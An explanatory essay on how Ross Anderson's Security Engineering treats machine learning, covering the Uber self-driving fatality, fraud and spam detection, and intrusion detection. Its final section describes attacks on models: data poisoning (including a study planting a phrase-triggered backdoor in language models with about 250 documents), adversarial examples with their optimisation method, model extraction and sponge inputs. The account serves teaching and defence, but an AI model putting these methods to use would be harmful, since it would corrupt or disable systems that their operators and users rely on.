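# Machine learning in Ross Anderson's Security Engineering, third edition (2020)

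## The book and its approach to systems that learn

*Security Engineering* is a textbook on building computer systems that stay dependable despite attacks, mistakes and bad luck. Ross Anderson (1956–2024), who held chairs at Cambridge and Edinburgh, wrote all three editions, published in 2001, 2008 and 2020. The third has 29 chapters and more than 1,100 pages, and its subjects include cryptography, access control, burglar alarms, banknote printing, nuclear weapons and elections. Machine learning, in which people fit software to examples instead of writing rules, takes up a small part of the book. The main account, section 25.3, is about eight pages long.

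Anderson came to the subject through industry, as his former student Frank Stajano recounts in a memoir (Stajano, in *Rossfest Festschrift in memory of Ross Anderson*, 2025). Before starting a doctorate, he read mathematics at Cambridge, adapted a fighter-bomber's navigation system for use in submarines, worked on cash machine security at Barclays Bank and helped design prepayment electricity meters for South Africa. In his first year as a doctoral student, he served as an expert witness for bank customers who had lost money to withdrawals they had not made. The banks insisted that their systems were secure and hinted that the customers were cheating. That work led to "Why Cryptosystems Fail" (1993), the paper that made his name, and to his habit, evident throughout the textbook, of collecting real failures and working out what went wrong. Near the end of his life he turned to AI. With Ilia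 Shumailov, another former student, he showed that language models trained on the output of earlier models eventually produce gibberish. *Nature* published the result after his death.

Each edition widened the subject. While writing the first, Anderson noticed that people's incentives were central to many of his stories, and he later helped found the research field of information security economics. By the second, he had concluded that engineers were neglecting psychology. The third deals with a world in which cars and medical devices contain software and connect to the internet, so a security hole can also be a safety hazard. Besides section 25.3, machine learning comes up in the chapters on banking, biometrics, network defence and surveillance. Anderson put the chapters online for comment as he wrote them, and they are free to read on Cambridge's website. In the University of Edinburgh's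 2026 course, also called *Security Engineering*, Woods and Li open their banking lecture by sending students to the free online copy of chapter 12.

### From written rules to examples

Chapter 25, *New Directions?*, includes a short history of artificial intelligence, a term whose meaning has changed over time. For Alan Turing and other pioneers it ranged from imitating human conversation to playing chess. In the 1960s it meant processing text, and in the 1980s it mostly meant rule-based systems. Japan funded these through its "fifth generation" computing programme, which pushed other countries to fund them too. From the 1990s the emphasis moved to programs that learn from examples.

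A programmer can build a spam filter by writing rules by hand, such as one that blocks any message containing a certain phrase. Alternatively, she can collect a few million messages that users have marked as spam or not spam, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers mostly match the users' labels. This adjustment is called training, and running the finished model on new mail is called inference. A model that assigns each input to a category is a classifier. A false positive is a harmless case that it wrongly flags, such as a legitimate message sent to the spam folder. Making the classifier less sensitive reduces false positives but lets more spam through. Every system Anderson discusses faces some version of this trade-off.

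A neural network is one kind of model trained this way. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. A network with many layers is called "deep". What the network has learned from its examples is spread across its weights, often millions of them, and no line of code defines spam or a pedestrian. An engineer therefore cannot simply inspect the network to see what it has learned.

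Anderson uses Google to illustrate a practical problem with machine learning. Amit Singhal, who ran the company's search engine from 2000 to 2016, kept machine learning out of it for years because he found it too hard to tell which of many inputs had produced a given ranking. If a network of hijacked computers was clicking on restaurants in Istanbul, an engineer could respond faster by changing a few "if" statements than by retraining a classifier. Machine learning's results eventually outweighed these concerns. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained a deep network that beat people at recognising traffic signs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton set records at classifying 1.2 million images, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Anderson writes that few research students wanted to study machine learning before AlphaGo, but nearly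 all did afterwards.

### Four parts of a dependable system

The opening chapter, *What Is Security Engineering?*, sets out Anderson's framework, in which a dependable system needs policy, mechanism, assurance and incentive. Policy is what the system is supposed to achieve. Mechanism is what carries out the policy. Anderson lists ciphers, access controls and tamper-resistant hardware, to which one can add a trained classifier. Assurance is how much people can rely on the mechanism. In chapter 28, *Assurance and Sustainability*, he describes it as an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way. Incentive covers the motives of the people who guard and maintain the system, and of those who attack it.

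Anderson's example is airport screening before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hijackers got their knives on board because the rules allowed blades of up to three inches. The screeners did their job, and better scanners would not have helped, because the fault lay in the policy. Anderson writes that the US government later spent billions on screening passengers, which is fairly ineffective, while $100 million spent on stronger cockpit doors removed most of the risk. He attributes this to incentives, because decision makers benefit more from visible measures than from effective ones.

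Anderson also warns about the word "system". He lists six meanings. The narrowest is a single component such as a smartcard, and the broader ones add the software around it, the staff who run it and finally the customers. He says that confusing these meanings causes many errors. The narrow meaning is tempting with machine learning, because a team can measure a classifier's accuracy on a set of test images and then report that the system works.

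In Chapter 25, Anderson argues that security engineers, who used to manage complexity in technology, are now running into complexity in human society. Self-driving cars are hard, he says, because of the people driving the other cars. Machine learning is hard because it finds false patterns in human behaviour along with real ones. Privacy is hard because social life is rich, and elections are hard because there are many political dirty tricks. In the closing chapter, *Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2020), he contrasts the good tools developed over seventy years for managing technical complexity with the lack of any for social complexity. He thinks it is not enough to study how a computer interacts with one person when it has to work among many people who also interact with each other.

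A thesis this broad can explain almost any failure after the event, so it is more useful to test it on a case documented in detail, such as the one in Anderson's chapter.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

A Volvo sport utility vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber was controlling the car, and one Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise it.

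In Anderson's one-paragraph account, the car's vision system "flapped" between identifying Herzberg as a pedestrian and as something else, and in the end did not recognise her because she was not on a crosswalk. Automatic emergency braking might have stopped the car, but Uber had turned it off because its false alarms were annoying. That left only the safety driver to stop the car, and the driver was watching TV.

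The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined the same events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had data from the car showing how the software labelled Herzberg and what path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
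| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
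| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The labels were unstable, as Anderson says, but "pedestrian" was never one of them. They came from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), not from the cameras, whose recordings show Herzberg only from about two seconds before impact.

The instability was fatal because of how Uber's engineers had connected the classifier to the software that predicted movement. The prediction software used an object's label and its tracking history, the record of where the object had been. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along the lane, and it gave an "other" object no expected direction. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each new label the software treated her as a newly discovered object, usually a stationary one.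 Even the correct label would not have guaranteed a correct prediction, because the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no expected destination. It might predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians for long enough to observe their speed. The NTSB investigators concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that called for deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or for a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the human took over. It did not warn the human that this second had begun. Uber told the investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently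 for no reason. After the second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It could not, because the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force at the permitted rate of change. So 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, and Anderson's short account conflates the reason it was off with the reason for the one-second delay in Uber's software. False alarms explain the delay. Volvo's system was off because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. In a simulation that Volvo ran for the investigators, its braking system avoided the collision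 in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are somewhat optimistic. If anything, the correction strengthens Anderson's argument in the same passage that combining subsystems means compromises, since combining Uber's system with Volvo's in Tempe meant disabling a safety device that the car already had.

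Video shows the driver looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her distraction by her personal phone throughout the trip. That finding concerns where she was looking and does not establish that she was "watching TV".

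Anderson doubts that a more conscientious supervisor would help much. He notes that an airline crew needs about eight seconds to regain proper control after an autopilot failure, and that a safety driver in a car will not do much better. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact. The two claims are compatible because the NTSB's attentive operator would have been watching all along, whereas Anderson's crews and drivers must first turn their attention back to the task. But people who stay attentive are hard to find. The operator in this crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the investigators called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

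The crash fits Anderson's four headings of policy, mechanism, assurance and incentives well, although he does not apply them to it himself. Uber's policy ranked avoiding needless braking above reducing harm in a crash that the car could no longer prevent. The mechanisms included a classifier that kept changing its answer and a predictor that could not cope with the changes. Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but those trips gave little assurance about how the car would handle a person crossing mid-block at night. Incentives are harder to document. The investigators blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. Anderson's rule in *Beyond "Computer Says No"* is to expect trouble when one party guards a system and another suffers when it fails, and Herzberg, who was killed, was neither a user nor a customer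 of Uber's system.

Nobody attacked the car, altered its inputs or tampered with its training data. A better classifier might have saved Herzberg, but so might a predictor that kept its history, a different braking rule, Volvo's own braking system or a driver who was watching the road. Uber's later changes support this, since several did not involve the classifier. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed and braked fully even when that could only make a collision less severe, and Uber left Volvo's system switched on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the investigators that the revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original point of impact.

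### How far can cars drive themselves?

The crash also informs Anderson's doubts about full automation. He uses the engineering profession's five levels of driving automation. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, but the human must watch the road and be ready to take over at no notice. At Level 3, the software monitors the road and the human is a fallback. A Level 4 car drives itself in some conditions without relying on a human, and a Level 5 car can do everything a human driver can. Anderson suggests that the car in Tempe was operating at Level 2 while its driver acted as if it were at Level 3.

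In 2020 the most advanced public service Anderson could cite was that of Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, which covered 50 square miles of Phoenix. It did not run in rain or dust storms, and control-centre staff monitored it in real time. He thought the service was so limited largely because other road users are unpredictable. When the car ahead signals a turn and slows down, a human driver holds her speed because she expects it to be gone by the time she arrives. An automatic braking system may not infer this and may throw her against her seat belt. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, drivers settle who goes first with a wave, a nod or a glance. Software that cannot exchange such signals has to wait for bigger gaps, which annoys the drivers behind. *New Directions?* gives eight students carrying a bed and an Indian temple procession as further examples of what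 a car may meet on the road. Anderson wondered whether Level 5 was feasible without artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

By the end of 2025, Waymo had expanded from one part of Phoenix to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where it carried paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Those cities have plenty of cyclists and double-parked vans, so Anderson's statement in his closing chapter that engineers "can't cope with cluttered city streets" is no longer true as written. His doubt about Level 5 has held up better. Waymo's service is at Level 4, because its cars keep to areas that the company has prepared for and remote staff advise them when they get stuck.

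The question of how to tell whether such a car is safe has stayed relevant longer. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson points out that anti-lock brakes are fairly easy to test because engineers understand the physics of skidding, while automatic emergency braking is harder to test because it has to interpret everything on the street ahead. Even crash statistics can be disputed. Tesla claimed that airbag deployments fell by 40 percent after drivers activated its Autosteer feature, and the US road safety regulator accepted the analysis. An insurance forensics company then went to court for the raw data. It said that the analysis had used only 13 percent of the data, and that deployments in the full set rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

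### Pattern matching, and who should be in charge

Anderson is skeptical of grand claims about AI. He writes in the chapter *New Directions?* that after AlphaGo, evangelists took over from the "pedantically cautious" statistics professors. Some promised conscious robots or immortality through uploading, and others foresaw robots taking over. He contrasts both groups with the old-school AI researchers, who told their students that "it's all just pattern matching" and that nobody has any idea about the nature of consciousness. His own summary of the chapter comes close to their view, saying that machine learning may be brilliant at matching patterns but lacks understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects on moral grounds to creating persons that are immortal and intelligent but not conscious, and Anderson replies that companies already meet that definition. He worries more about the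 history of corporate wrongdoing than about robots, and the most powerful learning systems belong to corporations.

The researchers' remark still holds as a statement about consciousness, since nothing that AI systems have achieved since 2020 settles what consciousness is. But it was misleading as a hint about what such systems would be able to do. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, some of them in a form that a computer can check line by line. One can still call the process pattern matching, but that is not a useful guide to the limits of what it can produce. The remark is also a weak answer to people who fear hostile machines, because a system does not have to be conscious to be capable or to do harm.

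Anderson preferred intelligence augmentation, building machines that extend what people can do, to artificial intelligence that replaces them. He cites Ben Shneiderman, a specialist in how people use computers, who argues that the most reliable and trustworthy systems combine human control with extensive automation. This combination comes naturally in flight control and life-support machinery. Anderson admits that it is much harder at the scale of a large technology company, where no staff could check millions of filtering decisions a second, and that people often end up serving the machine. The Uber car had plenty of automation and a human nominally in control, but she had to sit through the same loop night after night and be ready for the one second in which the software would hold back the brakes without telling her.

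## Fraud engines, spam filters and intrusion detection

Unlike the Uber car, payment systems, mail services and company networks have opponents, and engineers have used machine learning to defend them since the mid-1990s. In *New Directions?*, Anderson advises anyone who wants to use machine learning safely to study card fraud, spam and intrusion detection, where early learning systems faced real attackers.

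### How a fraud engine works

An online shop cannot inspect the card or see the customer, so it relies on a fraud engine, software that scores each payment and accepts or declines it. Chapter 12, *Banking and Bookkeeping*, describes the usual design. Engineers start from known methods of fraud and write code that extracts several dozen signals from the stream of transactions. Some signals suggest fraud, such as an IP address with a bad record or too many logons from one address. Others count in the customer's favour, such as a card that is "old but good". A trained model combines the signals into a score. *Displacing big data*, a study by Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton of how criminals evade such systems, describes how staff can handle doubtful orders by contacting the cardholder or asking for another means of payment. Staff must also keep revising the signals because fraudsters keep changing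 their methods.

Anderson writes that the signals appear to be the most important part of the design, more important than whether the model is a support vector machine or a Bayesian network, two older kinds of classifier. This is probably because a classifier can only separate payments that differ in some signal it receives. If a thief has the right card number, expiry date and address, no algorithm will find the fraud in those three fields. A record that thirty other cards were tried from the same internet address that morning might reveal it. Anderson cites no experiment for this ranking, and in image recognition deep networks have largely replaced hand-written signals. That approach is less promising for payments, because much of the useful evidence lies outside the payment itself and somebody has to decide to collect it.

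Designers can look for fraud with anomaly detection, which flags payments that depart from the usual pattern, or abuse detection, which flags payments that resemble known frauds. Most anomalies are legitimate, however. In the 1990s, Anderson's debit card would work for three payments whenever he visited the United States and then stop working. Small payments also used to set off alarms, because thieves make them to test stolen cards.

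Anderson finds abuse detection more convincing. His example is a list of suspicious cash machines kept by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Subscribing banks tell FICO whenever they decline a withdrawal, whether because of a stolen card, a wrong PIN or an empty account, and each report moves the machine up the list. After a thief tries three or four stolen cards, the machine reaches the top of the list and declines every card from a subscribing bank. The thief assumes that the remaining cards are useless and throws them away. By 2020 subscribing banks accounted for over 40 percent of the bank cards issued worldwide. The method needs no model of how each customer normally behaves, although it must occasionally turn away an honest customer who uses the machine next.

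Pooled reports also expose attacks that look harmless to any one shop. A thief who has only a card number can guess the expiry date on websites that check nothing else, then the security code on websites that check both, and then the address. Anderson reports that this worked against Visa cards. Mastercard monitored guesses centrally and blocked a number after about ten failures, which let attackers block other people's cards.

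Central banks have since tried machine learning on pooled payments. In *Project Hertha* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England used simulated transactions to test whether analysing payments across a whole system reveals more than each bank can see alone. The system-wide analysis helped banks find 12 percent more illicit accounts, and improved detection of criminal behaviour they had not seen before by 26 percent. These results are encouraging for pooling, but the simulated criminals did not study the system and change their methods, as real ones can.

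### What a false positive costs

Anderson calls false positives the big problem for both approaches. He notes that modern payment systems handle tens of thousands of transactions a second. At 10,000 a second, nearly all of them honest, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent means about 10 wrong refusals every second, or more than 860,000 a day. That rate might be impressive in research, but a bank's call centre could not keep up with the complaints.

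Online shops can do much worse than that. According to *Banking and Bookkeeping*, British websites may turn away as much as 4 percent of shopping baskets because of their fraud engines. Suppose a site refuses 4 baskets in every 100, and nearly all of the 4 are honest. If engineers cut the false positives by a quarter, the site accepts 97 baskets instead of 96, so its sales rise by about 1 percent. This estimate assumes that refused baskets are of average value and that refused shoppers don't try again with another card. If half of the refused baskets were real frauds, the same improvement would add only half as much.

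Given this arithmetic, Anderson asks who in the company should own the fraud engine. A finance director sees it as a cost to minimise, whereas a marketing director will happily pay to improve it in return for 1 percent more sales. Even if two companies start with the same engineers, data and model, the one where marketing owns the engine will have a better one in a few years.

When a customer disputes an online card payment, the shop usually bears the loss, and its bank typically charges it another $100 to $200. Anderson suggests that shared liability might work better, because banks know far more than shops about patterns of fraud. Hutchings and colleagues describe how the present arrangement helps fraudsters. A shop that suspects a stolen card asks the bank that issued it, but the bank may be slow to reply because it stands to lose nothing. Fraudsters exploit the delay by buying things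 that the shop must deliver quickly.

### Tesco Bank's weekend

Anderson's example of a fraud engine failing is an attack on Tesco Bank, the banking arm of a British supermarket chain. On Saturday 5 November 2016, criminals in Brazil began posting large payments against its customers' accounts, using a mobile device to send magnetic-strip data through a contactless interface. Mastercard had warned the bank the day before about a new type of card scam, but the bank had not updated its fraud engine. The attack produced more fraud alerts than the bank's weekend procedures could handle. Staff took until Monday to block the bogus payments, and they blocked many honest ones too. They restored normal service on Wednesday.

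The British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined Tesco Bank £16.4 million in 2018, and its announcement supports the main points of Anderson's account. The FCA found that the bank had not taken proper care over its fraud detection rules, had not responded urgently enough, and had not properly addressed "a very specific warning" until the attack was under way. The announcement does not name Mastercard as the source of the warning. It also criticises how the bank designed and distributed its debit card, so the fraud engine was protecting a card that already had weaknesses.

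The size of the fraud is less clear. The FCA put the attackers' takings at £2.26 million over 48 hours. Anderson gives £2.2 million in bogus transactions from 8,261 accounts, with eventual losses of £700,000. Tesco Bank (2018) said that 34 transactions had debited customers' accounts. Some of these figures may include payments that the bank later stopped or recovered, but the 8,261 accounts and the 34 transactions cannot both describe customers who had money taken. The fine was far larger than the loss by any of these figures. It would have been £33.6 million without two successive reductions of 30 percent, one for the bank's cooperation, compensation and partial success in stopping the fraud, and the other for settling early.

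The bank needed somebody on duty to read the warning and write a rule. A better learning algorithm would probably not have helped, because the bank had a day's notice of a new scam and presumably few examples, if any, on which to train a model.

### False votes and changed tickets

Fraudsters and spammers also study the defences. Mail services train their spam filters on the messages that users report, so spammers sent spam to accounts they controlled at the big webmail companies and marked it "not spam". Corrupting a model's training data in this way is called poisoning. The companies responded by building a second learning system to find and discard false votes before the main filter was trained on them.

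Honest user reports can also cause a filter to hide legitimate mail. Hutchings and colleagues point out that once users' reports define spam, it means whatever people do not want in their inbox today, rather than unsolicited bulk mail. If a few users report boarding passes or electricity bills, the filter may start hiding them from everyone, so the mail companies have to exempt such messages.

Airline ticket fraudsters bypassed the fraud model instead of trying to corrupt it. In Anderson's example, a fraudster uses a stolen card to buy a ticket from London to New York, which passes the fraud check. Just before departure, he changes the destination to a high-risk one such as Lagos, which would have faced a stricter check at purchase. *Displacing big data*, Anderson's source for this part of the chapter, describes the same trick without specifying a route. The fraud engine may have scored the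 first ticket reasonably. The weakness is in the airline's procedure, which applies the strict check to purchases but not to changes.

Fraudsters adapt to each new signal used to detect them. They used to buy one-way flights with stolen cards, until one-way bookings became a warning sign. They then added return flights that nobody meant to use, which cost them nothing. They also book late, so that the plane leaves before anyone can confirm the fraud. An airline could treat late booking as suspicious, but that would annoy honest travellers, and the airline may make more money by tolerating some fraud. On underground forums, criminals recommend small travel agencies that cannot afford fraud detection, and some suggest applying for jobs at the companies that supply it.

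Hutchings and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run just to stay in the same place. They contrast it with weather forecasting, since "thunderclouds do not cheat". But they do not think defenders are bound to lose, because a business knows far more about how its customers behave than a criminal trying to imitate them does.

### Google's hand-made signals

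Google's search engineers had opponents too, since companies that sell higher rankings constantly manipulated the ranking signals. This gave Amit Singhal more reason to want to trace each bad result to its cause. Anderson's statement that Google avoided machine learning for years needs a small qualification. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* reports that Singhal approved RankBrain, a learned component that beat Google's own engineers by 10 percent at judging pages. He hesitated to go further because such models were unpredictable and hard to inspect.

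Singhal's reasoning remained influential at Google after he left. In a court exhibit on the US Department of Justice's website, a Google engineer says that the vast majority of ranking signals are hand-crafted so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* identifies the engineer as Kim. Another exhibit from the department describes how Google nevertheless came to rely more on learned signals. Its engineers found that they could break down the output of DeepRank, a deep network, into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining the two kinds gave better results. Google also avoids simply predicting what users will click, partly because clicks are easy to manipulate. It therefore adopted machine learning in a form that let its engineers keep some of the control Singhal had wanted.

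### Intruders in the network

Machine learning has had much less success at detecting intruders in company networks. Anderson credits Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson with the first good explanation of this, in a 2010 paper. They pointed out that training data are scarce, research is remote from practice, detectors are hard to evaluate and mistakes are expensive. In Anderson's summary, the main obstacle is that learning systems cannot cope with new kinds of attack.

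Intrusion detection has less labelled training data than bank fraud detection. A theft from a bank leaves money in the wrong place, and the victim usually complains, so the bank gets a labelled example of fraud. When an intruder copies confidential files, all the records may still be correct, and users may not notice. Without reliable labels, engineers cannot properly train a detector or find out how many intrusions it misses. Network traffic also contains many strange but harmless packets, many of them produced by faulty software, so investigators often find nothing significant in the patterns a model flags as abnormal.

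Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Anderson's generous estimate is ten real attacks per million sessions. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million sessions. Even if it caught all ten attacks, staff would have to look through about 100 false alarms for each real attack, and they would soon stop looking carefully.

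New attacks are the hardest problem because neither method of detection handles them well. A detector that looks for the signatures of known attacks is fairly precise but misses new ones, while one that looks for departures from normal traffic might notice a new attack but raises more false alarms. Anderson concludes that AI has never been much use for defending a large company's network against skilled attackers.

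That remains a fair description of the detectors he had in mind, but AI has become good at a related task, finding flaws in programs before an attacker uses them. In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Their automated systems combined language models with older tools for analysing code. The systems found and repaired dozens of flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, and also found 18 real ones. Repairing such flaws makes a company's network harder to enter, but attackers can use the same tools to search for a way in.

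Success at finding software flaws does not carry over directly to detecting intruders. A system that flags a possible flaw can often run the program to see whether it crashes, and so discard false alarms. No equally quick test can show whether an employee's odd login at midnight is an attack. Evidence from live networks is also harder to interpret. The security company Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57 percent of the organisations whose intrusions it investigated in 2024 first learned of them from someone outside. That suggests that many organisations' own monitoring still misses intruders. But the sample leaves out organisations that caught an intruder early and never needed to call Mandiant, and the figure does not separate those that used machine learning from those that did not.

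## Attacks on machine-learning models and the defences the book proposes

In section 25.3.2 of *New Directions?*, Anderson describes at least four types of attack on machine-learning models. An attacker can corrupt the data from which a model learns, make the finished model give wrong answers, extract secrets from it, or slow it down until it is useless. Spammers attack one kind of learning system by voting for their own messages, and the same method works on other kinds.

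### Corrupting what a model learns

In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Trolls immediately began teaching it racist and offensive language, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Anderson uses Tay to show how easily people can corrupt a model that keeps training while in use.

A model that stops learning before its release is harder for attackers to influence, but it still depends on everyone who handled its data. Engineers usually show a large network its training examples in random order. In *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, the slides of a 2021 talk, Anderson describes an attack that changes only this order. Someone who wants to bias a credit-scoring model against women, and be able to deny it, can start its training with ten rich men and ten poor women. Every record is genuine and correctly labelled, so checking the records one by one would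 not reveal the attack.

Language models are trained on text from across the web, much of which anyone can write. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text. An attacker therefore does not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which many people had assumed was necessary. However, the planted behaviour was harmless, and the leading models are much larger than those in the experiment.

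### Small changes and wrong answers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep networks for recognising images were vulnerable to such changes. Given an image x, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign x + r to a wrong category of their choice, while keeping every pixel within its valid range of 0 to 1. Finding the exact answer is hard, so they had a standard optimisation program minimise

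c × |r| + loss(x + r, wrong category).

The loss is low when the network gives the wrong answer they want, and c sets how much the size of the change matters.

The attack worked on every image tried and every network studied. AlexNet, with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had set their records in 2012, classified a series of altered pictures as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. Random noise does far less harm than deliberately chosen changes. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hard for people to read, but chosen changes about one-sixteenth as strong made it misclassify every digit.

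A linear classifier shows why the choice matters so much. It weights and adds its inputs as a single unit of a neural network does, then compares the total score with a threshold. Suppose that an attacker may change each input by at most e. To raise the score as far as possible, she adds e to every input with a positive weight and subtracts e from every input with a negative one. Every change now pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

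e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and e = 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1. An input that fell 0.8 short of the threshold now exceeds it by 0.2, although no part of it has changed by more than 0.01. If she chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical shift would be only 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. When the weights are equal in size, the ratio of her shift to the typical random shift is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 32 here and would be 1,000 for an image with a million inputs.

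A deep network is not linear, but an attacker who has its weights can calculate whether slightly brightening each pixel would raise or lower a score, then apply the same rule. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate after each. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that people often blamed deep networks for the problem, even though linear classifiers share it. Anderson similarly says that researchers found complicated malware classifiers no harder to evade than linear ones if the attacker used the right method.

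Attackers can also fool models with physical objects. Anderson's examples are small stickers that made a car's vision system read a 30 mph sign as 60 mph, and coloured spectacles that made a face recognition system mistake the man wearing them for a woman, or fail to recognise him at all. These changes are easy to see, but a passer-by would probably not think of them as an attack.

### Why attacks transfer

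An attacker often does not need the target model, because she can develop an attack on her own model and use it against another trained on the same or similar data. Anderson explains that a model's blind spots depend on its training data, so models with similar data tend to share them. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites research linking an attack's transfer between models to how closely its changes to the input line up with a model's weights.

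In the linear example, suppose a second classifier also has 1,000 weights of size 0.1, and 800 of them have the same sign as the first classifier's. Then 800 of the attacker's changes push its score the way she wants and 200 push it the other way, so the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 600 = 0.6. This is more than half the effect she had on the first classifier, and she doesn't need to know any of the second classifier's weights to achieve it.

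An attack that works on one model is far from certain to work on another, though. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits so that one small neural network misread all of them, but a slightly larger network misread only 6.6 percent. Digits altered to defeat one of the linear classifiers fooled both networks nearly half the time, while random noise twice as strong fooled them at most 5 percent of the time.

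### Copying a model and recovering its data

An attacker can copy a model that a company keeps on its own servers by querying it. Anderson cites Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who sent a model chosen inputs and used its outputs to build better and better approximations. If a linear classifier with 1,000 weights and a threshold reports exact scores, 1,001 well-chosen queries provide enough equations to solve for all 1,001 unknowns. More complicated models take more queries and usually yield only an approximation, but that may be good enough. Copying a large model can cost much less than training one from scratch, and the attacker can also use the copy to develop adversarial examples.

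A model can also reveal secrets about the people in its training data. Large networks can store a great deal, and memorising an unusual case is often the easiest way to deal with it in training. Anderson therefore warns readers to be wary when a business says that a classifier trained on a million medical records contains no personal data because it is "statistical machine learning". Patients with the rarest conditions are the most likely to be memorised and perhaps the easiest to identify. One remedy is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that no single person's record can affect the result much. Anderson describes its use in machine learning as an active research topic.

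### Inputs that take too long

Anderson's group worked on the remaining type of attack, denial of service. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues looked for inputs of normal length that make a model use as much time or energy as possible. The attack exploits the shortcuts engineers use to make models efficient on average.

Language models split text into pieces called tokens. A common word may be one token, while an unfamiliar string breaks into many. The paper's example is "athazagoraphobia", which becomes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one typing error. More tokens require more computation, and a translation model also has to repeat much of its calculation for every token it writes, so an input that produces a long, rambling translation adds work in both ways.

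The researchers used a genetic algorithm to find such inputs. They started with a pool of random texts, measured the resources needed to process each one, and kept the tenth that needed the most. They then joined the left part of one of these texts to the right part of another, made a few random changes and repeated the process. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model if she can time its replies.

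In the 2021 revision of *Sponge Examples*, the attack's effect varies widely by task. On a short test of whether sentences were grammatical, it raised energy use on a graphics processor by only 11 percent. On one English-to-German translator, it raised energy use 31-fold and processing time 26-fold. The team also attacked Microsoft's commercial Azure translator with inputs of just 50 characters, raising the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. The researchers paid for the service, ran the tests at night and told Microsoft what they had found.

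Anderson writes that a confusing image can take 20 percent more time and that confusing text can make a system hundreds of times slower. Neither figure matches the paper well. In both versions of the paper, confusing images used 1 to 3 percent more energy than natural ones, a difference too small to observe reliably on a graphics processor. Image networks usually resize every picture to the same dimensions, so an attacker cannot create extra steps. She can only reduce the number of zeros inside the network, because some chips save energy by skipping zeros.

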